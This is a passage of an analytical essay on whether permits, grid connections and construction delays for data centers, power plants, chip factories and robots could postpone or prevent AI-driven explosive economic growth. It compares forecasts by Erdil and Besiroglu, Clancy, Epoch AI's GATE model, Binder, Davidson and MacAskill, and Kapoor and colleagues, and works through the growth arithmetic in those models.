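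China also seems to avoid local opposition to data centers, but protest is risky there, so the lack of it is weak evidence that residents consent. Nearly 90 data centers are planned for the city of Ulanqab, and China Money Network's *China’s Data Center Boom* (2026) reports no notable public resistance. At Horinger, satellite images show that villages were removed to make room for data centers.

### The Gulf states

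The Gulf states have cheap energy, plenty of money and governments that can assign land by decree. They can also buy American chips with US permission. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners planned to use 1 GW of it, with the first 200 MW due in 2026.

Building there avoids a county zoning vote but requires US government approval to export the chips. The government didn't approve a first large batch for G42, the Emirati company behind the campus, until November 2025, and it capped the batch at the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. With their servers, those would draw about 70 MW, less than 2% of the campus's planned power capacity. The government can approve more chips or stop approving them at any time.

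Building a power supply takes time in Abu Dhabi too. A state-backed project there combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with a very large battery to supply 1 GW around the clock. Its developers announced it in January 2025 and aimed to finish in 2027. That schedule is faster than getting an American grid connection but slower than renting turbines, as xAI did. The whole 5 GW campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the country does now, and any gas turbines for it would come from the same few manufacturers. A campus in Abu Dhabi would also be within range of Iranian missiles.

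### Data centers in orbit

A satellite in the right orbit has sunlight nearly all the time, needs no grid connection and has no neighbors. Plans for data centers in orbit are far larger than the hardware launched so far. The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Data center satellites still need permits, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million of them. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure in space, but in *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities*, China in Space expected the details to stay vague until the government published more documents.

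A one-gigawatt data center in orbit would need about 3 square kilometers of solar panels, plus large radiators, because heat can escape into a vacuum only by radiation. SpaceX has talked of 100 kilowatts of computing per ton. At that ratio, the data center would weigh 10,000 tons and take 100 launches of a rocket that carries 100 tons. Technicians couldn't easily replace failed chips in orbit.

Free sunlight in orbit would save little money, because electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of an AI data center on the ground, on the earlier estimates. The case for orbit depends on speed, and it would become strong only if launches got much cheaper and more frequent while waits on the ground stayed long. Moving data centers to orbit also wouldn't relieve a shortage of chips.

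### What the United States built from 1940 to 1944

People often cite the Second World War as evidence that a rich country can build far faster when it decides to. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output each year on average. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, finished the first complete bomber there in the fall of 1942, and was making about one an hour by 1944. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took 244 days to build. By 1943 the average was about 42 days, mainly because shipyards welded large sections together before moving them to the slipway. The first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, took about a year to build, compared with ten years for Vogtle 3, though Vogtle 3 also had to make electricity and meet modern safety standards.

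During World War II, Congress let agencies sign contracts without competitive bids and occupy land before a court had settled the price. Officials stopped civilian car production in February 1942 and most nonessential construction two months later. Many of today's rules did not yet exist, since NEPA and the modern Clean Air Act date from 1970.

Government money probably mattered as much as the lack of rules. The government paid for about two thirds of the new factories and bought what they made, so manufacturers didn't have to worry about being left with an empty plant. Makers of turbine blades now have that worry, and a public guarantee to buy their output for 15 years might help them more than any permit reform.

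The wartime buildup was expensive and caused serious harm. Military spending reached about 40% of GDP, compared with 1.4% for AI infrastructure in early 2026. Homebuilding fell by about 80% between 1941 and 1944. Some of the welded ships cracked, and a few broke in half. About 1,500 people around Hanford had to leave, some with 30 days' notice. The government is still cleaning up the radioactive waste there, which is expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

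The comparison is weak in several ways. In 1940, about one American worker in seven was unemployed and car factories were ready to be converted, whereas electricians and transformer plants are already busy today. Most Americans also supported the war effort, while most now oppose having a data center nearby. The economy grew by about 15% a year from 1940 to 1944, but that was only half the rate of explosive growth, and some of it came from putting idle people and machines back to work.

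The wartime record is least encouraging for electricity. Utilities expanded their generating capacity from about 40 GW to 49 GW in those four years, or 5% a year, while the electricity they produced rose by about 60%. Most of the increase came from running existing plants harder, at about 53% of their maximum output, up from 41%. American power plants now average about 38%, but they have less room to increase output than that figure suggests. Much of today's capacity is wind and solar, which can't produce more on demand, and many of the gas plants that stand idle in April are needed on the hottest afternoons of August. Data centers with flexible connections could use some of the spare capacity. Meeting the rest of the demand would require new plants, which utilities added slowly even during the war.

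## Do these delays rule out explosive growth?

Delays could postpone explosive growth, lower its peak or prevent it. Suppose growth would reach 40% a year in 2040 without delays. If growth reaches that rate in 2045 instead, the delays have postponed it. If growth levels off at 32%, they have lowered the peak. If growth never passes 20%, they have prevented explosive growth as usually defined, although 20% a year would still be about twice the pace of China's long boom.

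### Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu make a detailed case for explosive growth, with three premises:

1. AI becomes able to do most or all of the work that people do.
2. Investors can then pay for more AI workers, just as they pay for more machines. No economy has ever been able to expand its workforce that way.
3. Nothing else keeps growth below 30% a year.

They test the last premise against nine objections and estimate how likely each one is to block explosive growth.

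| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Why they don't put it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of AI | 10–33% | The gains are so large that a worldwide ban would be hard to keep up for decades |
| Shortages of land, energy or physical capital | 10–33% | The world could use far more land and energy than it does |
| Slow automation | 10–33% | Even a slow transition would probably take no more than 30 to 40 years |
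| AI that people can't rely on or control | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter |
| Flawed growth statistics | 10–33% | Statistical agencies would adapt |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers would raise output even without new ideas |
| A preference for human-made goods and services | 1–10% | It would have to cover too many tasks |
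| No recent invention sped up growth this much | 1–10% | None of them could replace workers in general |
| The laws of physics | 1–10% | The economy is nowhere near the limits |

The row on regulation mostly concerns rules for AI itself, such as limits on training or a ban on AI in courtrooms. These rules may become hard to enforce as training gets cheaper. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu estimates that the cost of a training run falls by about 60% a year, so a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. Cheaper AI would not make it easier to evade permit rules for a gigawatt power plant, because nobody can build one in secret.

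Erdil and Besiroglu also cite England's attempt to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. Smugglers took them abroad anyway, and England gave up the ban. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep an invention to itself, but weak evidence that a county can't keep out a gas plant, which a developer can't smuggle in. Even export bans can work when the product is hard enough to copy, as Huawei's shortage of AI chips shows.

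Permits for factories and power plants matter more to the row on shortages. Erdil and Besiroglu first use economic history to estimate a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower this estimate, partly because they see so much room to expand. For example, only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land is built up. Even if each unit of output always needed as much built-up land as it does today, the rest would allow about 16 years of growth at 30% a year. This calculation does not account for whether anyone has permission to build on that land.

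Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at 33% to 66%, assuming that AI learns to do most or all tasks. If the nine objections they consider were independent, their estimates would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. But they argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because a very capable AI would help people get around most bottlenecks. That seems right for engineering problems but more doubtful for permits, which can depend on zoning votes that better engineering wouldn't settle.

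### Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks"

Assuming AI can do most or all human tasks, Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, and Besiroglu puts it at 65%. Clancy expects a different obstacle in each industry: crops need time to grow, drugs need trials, buildings need planning permission and environmental studies, and lawyers and plumbers need licenses. No single obstacle would stop explosive growth, but Clancy thinks that together they probably would.

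This rests on a simple model of research. Inventing something takes many different tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced researchers retrain for the other half, research goes only twice as fast. Research also gets harder, so each task needs 1% more work every year. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%, roughly as it did in the 20th century.

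The result depends heavily on the pace of automation. If machines took over 5% of the remaining tasks each year, growth in this model would take about 56 years to rise from 2% to 20%. At 10% a year, it would take about 24 years. Small bottlenecks that people gradually clear would therefore postpone explosive growth, perhaps by decades. They would prevent it only if new ones kept appearing, which Clancy considers just as likely.

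### Institutions that change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to change the world. But they think fields where mistakes are dangerous will adopt AI decades after its invention.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that people and organizations will hold back AI's effects on society more than limits on AI's abilities will. One of its examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The drug rentosertib fits this pattern, since its trials take far longer than its design did.

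Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as permanent. They ask, for instance, whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how to reform the institutions that approve drugs. They also criticize people who protect existing rules for their own sake. They give no figure for economic growth, so their position is compatible with 5% a year and perhaps much more.

Whether slow institutions merely postpone explosive growth depends on how much the delays differ between industries. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy eight times as large. If every industry adopts it 20 years late and the gain then arrives over eight years, growth still reaches 30% a year. If some industries adopt it immediately and others take up to 40 years, the same gain may add only about 5% a year. Delays of different lengths in drugs, housing, power and law would therefore do more to prevent explosive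 growth than one long delay shared by all of them.

### Robots that build robots

The opposite view is that AI will soon run the physical economy too. Researchers call this an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots. Davidson and MacAskill, of the AI research group Forethought, expect three stages (*When will AI transform the physical world?*): first people do physical work under AI's direction, then robots make more robots without human help, and finally machines assemble products with atomic precision.

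Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles every week. That pace would leave almost no time for permits. If each new factory waited one month for approval, the economy could still double every week only if factories were productive enough to double in number every eight hours without the wait.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more moderate estimate. It uses US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and what buildings and equipment they own, to calculate how fast the economy could copy itself if robots did all the work. It estimates that the economy could double about once a year, or in "well under two years" after allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

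Binder argues that growth is slow today because a new factory is of little use without workers to run it. Robots would remove that limit cheaply. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

These figures describe physical output, not GDP. Binder doesn't try to convert them into GDP because prices would change so much. The number of machines could therefore double every two years without GDP growing by 30%, particularly if people spent most of their money on things that stayed scarce.

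The calculation also appears to leave out permits and grid connections. With a two-year wait for all new capital, a fully automated economy that would otherwise double every year would double every two years, growing by 41% a year. With a five-year wait, it would grow by about 25% a year, just short of explosive growth.

Getting started would take longer. In Binder's simulation, the present economy takes several years to double its total output and about four years to double its electricity generation. American power plants now produce roughly 500 GW on average, so doubling that in four years would mean adding about 125 GW of average output a year. The United States added about 11 GW in 2024, and even China added only 94 GW.

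Robot production is also far behind. Production of all types of robots doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and it can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of high-precision gears currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of AI that can do all human cognitive work. The gap is still large even though many of those robots would be simpler than humanoids and Epoch AI expects the gear limit to rise.

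### How the forecasts treat construction time

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, treats construction time as an extra cost. For ordinary physical capital, the amount investors have to spend is

spending = new capital + (a / 2) × (new capital)² / existing capital,

where a is roughly the number of years in which the economy could double its capital without much extra cost. If a is 2 and the economy has 100 units of capital, adding 10 units in a year costs 11, adding 30 costs 39, and adding 100 costs 200. Fast growth gets expensive, but the new capital starts working immediately. A rich enough investor can always avoid the wait. Project Jupiter's developers could not do that with their pipeline, even though it was cheap compared with the campus.

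For computing, *GATE* makes the extra cost rise more steeply and sets the timescale at two years. The two-year figure comes from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region. It looks optimistic for the United States, where TSMC's Arizona factory took 3.5 years to build and Micron's New York plant will take at least four. Users can raise the timescale to four years. The paper lists electricity supply, infrastructure bottlenecks and rules against automating certain jobs as things to add in future versions.

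Erdil and Besiroglu do model a delay, in an appendix. They assume that investment turns into working capital gradually, with some arriving almost immediately and some much later. If the average delay is T years and capital would grow at rate b without it, the growth rate g is

g = b / (1 + g × T).

In steady growth, *GATE*'s formula for ordinary capital gives exactly the same result if a is twice T. The earlier delay equation, in which all capital is delayed by the full L years, gives lower growth.

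| Growth without delay (b) | Average delay | Growth if capital arrives gradually | Growth if all capital waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 years | 21% | 20% |
| 30% | 5 years | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| 100% | 2 years | 50% | 43% |
| 100% | 5 years | 36% | 26.5% |

The choice hardly matters when delays are short and growth is slow, but it matters a lot in the last row, the case that forecasters of explosive growth care about. The last column is more realistic for a power plant or a chip factory, because neither produces anything until it is nearly finished.

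Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that delays of a few years would reduce growth to about 60% of its level without them, and conclude that they can ignore the effect. That isn't quite safe on their own figures, because their basic calculation gives 30% growth if people save 20% of their income, and 60% of that is only 18%. To get back to 30%, b would have to double. In their model, this would happen once computing had become about 63% cheaper, which would take three and a half years at the rate they assume, or about five if all capital were delayed for the full time.

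On these assumptions, construction delays would postpone explosive growth by a few years but not prevent it. But the calculation assumes that cheaper AI workers can make up for missing buildings and machines. If cognitive and physical work are poor substitutes for each other, cheaper computing helps much less, and the delays could keep growth below 30% for much longer.

| Source | What it expects | How it treats construction time |
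|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 33–66% chance of explosive growth this century, if AI can do most or all tasks | Models a gradual delay in an appendix |
| Clancy and Besiroglu | Clancy 10–20%, Besiroglu 65%, if AI can do most or all tasks | Leave it to judgment |
| *GATE* | Depends on the settings a user chooses | Models it as an extra cost |
| Binder | Physical output doubles in under two years | Models construction but not approvals |
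| Davidson and MacAskill | Possible doubling times as short as a week | The weekly case assumes it away |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Institutions set the pace; no growth figure | Leave it to judgment |

### What economists and forecasters expect

In a survey cited by Clancy and Besiroglu in 2023, only 20% of economic experts thought that AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had. Another 61% were uncertain. The survey is now old for such a fast-moving subject. Even the experts who agreed may not have expected explosive growth, because the internet never brought growth anywhere near 30%, and an invention with twice its effect wouldn't either.

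Specialists who have given a probability disagree widely. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2021 report by Davidson that tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. They call anything below 20% unreasonably low, which would rule out nearly all of Clancy's range. In the debate, Besiroglu accepted anything from 25% to 75%. These are a few people's judgments, all made before the AI advances and data center disputes of 2026. They are also little help in judging the effect of permits, because none of them separates it from the effect of other obstacles.

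### Would large gains make governments drop their rules?

Erdil and Besiroglu think governments would probably relax rules that held back explosive growth. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties because governments wanted the military advantage, rather than to nuclear energy, which many countries regulated heavily. Clancy objects that this assumes the conclusion, because governments would feel pressure to relax the rules only if AI was already producing enormous gains, and it may not produce them while the rules still apply.

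Recent events support both sides. Mississippi let xAI run gas turbines without an air permit, and federal agencies have loosened several rules for data centers and robotaxis. As Binder points out, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release, but the controls were temporary. National governments seem willing to accommodate AI.

Local governments have much less reason to speed up approvals. A data center's profits go mostly to a company and its investors elsewhere, while its neighbors get the noise, the pollution and possibly higher electricity bills. New Mexico's State Land Office refused Project Jupiter's pipeline partly because the state would earn so little from it. Delay was expensive for the developers, but the office would have received none of the money they saved by avoiding it.

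Large benefits to a country don't reliably change local rules when the people who would benefit don't vote there. In housing, for example, land-use rules became stricter after 1970, even though looser ones would probably have made homes cheaper and builders more productive. Developers could share more of the gains with the neighbors, which would be easier if AI became as profitable as Erdil and Besiroglu expect. A national government could also overrule local governments.

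### Is one permissive country enough?

Binder writes that "someone would say yes." He expects robot factories to move to whichever state or country allows them, and others to follow once they see how rich it gets. If a country with 1% of world output allowed them and its economy doubled every year while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, world growth would pass 30% in five to six years. That country would then produce about 28% of world output. If its economy doubled every two years instead, world growth would take about 17 years to pass 30%.

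A country that approved projects quickly would still need the other inputs to growth. No country now combines fast approvals with its own supply of the best chips. The United States connects power slowly, while China and the Gulf states can't freely buy American chips. Fast approval in one country would therefore have limited effect for now. A country that started with only 1% of world output would also have to import most of its first machines from countries with slower rules.

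Moving is much easier within the United States, as xAI showed by putting a power plant just across the state line in Mississippi. But the pause in Texas showed that a permissive state can become stricter. A place that approves every project also gets most of the noise, traffic and strain on the grid.

Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether one could develop advanced AI later than its rivals but still expand its industry faster. Such governments can clear land and ignore protests. If one of them acquired capable AI and enough chips, delays in democracies might change which countries grew explosively without preventing explosive growth.

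### Does resistance grow with the pace of change?

In 2026, the number of opposition groups and local moratoria on data centers grew much faster than American data center capacity. But there were very few of them to begin with, and construction still set a record. So far, this shows that people react to fast building, but not that they can stop it.

If faster growth did bring longer delays, it would partly limit itself. Suppose new capital is delayed by two years, plus another year for every 10 percentage points of growth. An economy with b = 100% would then settle at a delay of almost five years and grow at about 27%, compared with 43% if the delay stayed at two years. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that delays that lengthen with growth lower its peak rate without stopping it. A permanent cap on new building would limit growth far more if it applied everywhere.

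Resistance could also weaken. Besiroglu suggests that AI might take away most of the value of human labor and automate the suppression of protests, leaving the people who profit from AI to shape the rules. Binder similarly worries that governments would have less reason to listen to citizens they no longer need as taxpayers or soldiers. Delays might then disappear because people could no longer object. A happier possibility is that people who share in the gains become more willing to accept a power plant nearby.

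### How much could software and services do alone?

If AI could raise output enough without new factories, permits would matter much less. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what happens when AI makes some tasks almost free and people move to the tasks that remain. If a share f still needs people, output rises by a factor of

(1 / f)^(1 / (1 − σ)),

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks, and is below 1. Suppose AI takes over all cognitive work, half of all tasks are physical, and σ is 0.5. Output then becomes four times as large. Without the move to other jobs it would only double, as in the earlier example.

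A fourfold increase over five years would mean growth of 32% a year, enough to count as explosive. Over ten years it would mean 15%, and over 20 years 7%. Growth that ended after five years would not meet Besiroglu's stricter definition, which requires very fast growth for at least a decade.

Five years is extremely fast for a change like this. Half the workforce would have to leave offices for construction sites, factories and hospitals, and they would need tools and buildings there. In the formula, machines and equipment move with the workers at no cost and without delay. But much of that equipment would have to come from new factories, which would face the same construction delay.

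Adding AI workers also requires construction, because they run on chips in data centers. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, one H100 chip does slightly more computation than a human brain. Matching the American workforce of about 165 million would then take around 100 million chips, or nearly 90 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The estimate for the brain could easily be too low by a factor of ten. Better software could reduce the number of chips needed, and AI workers don't need sleep. But running billions of AI workers would still require building and powering a great many data centers first.
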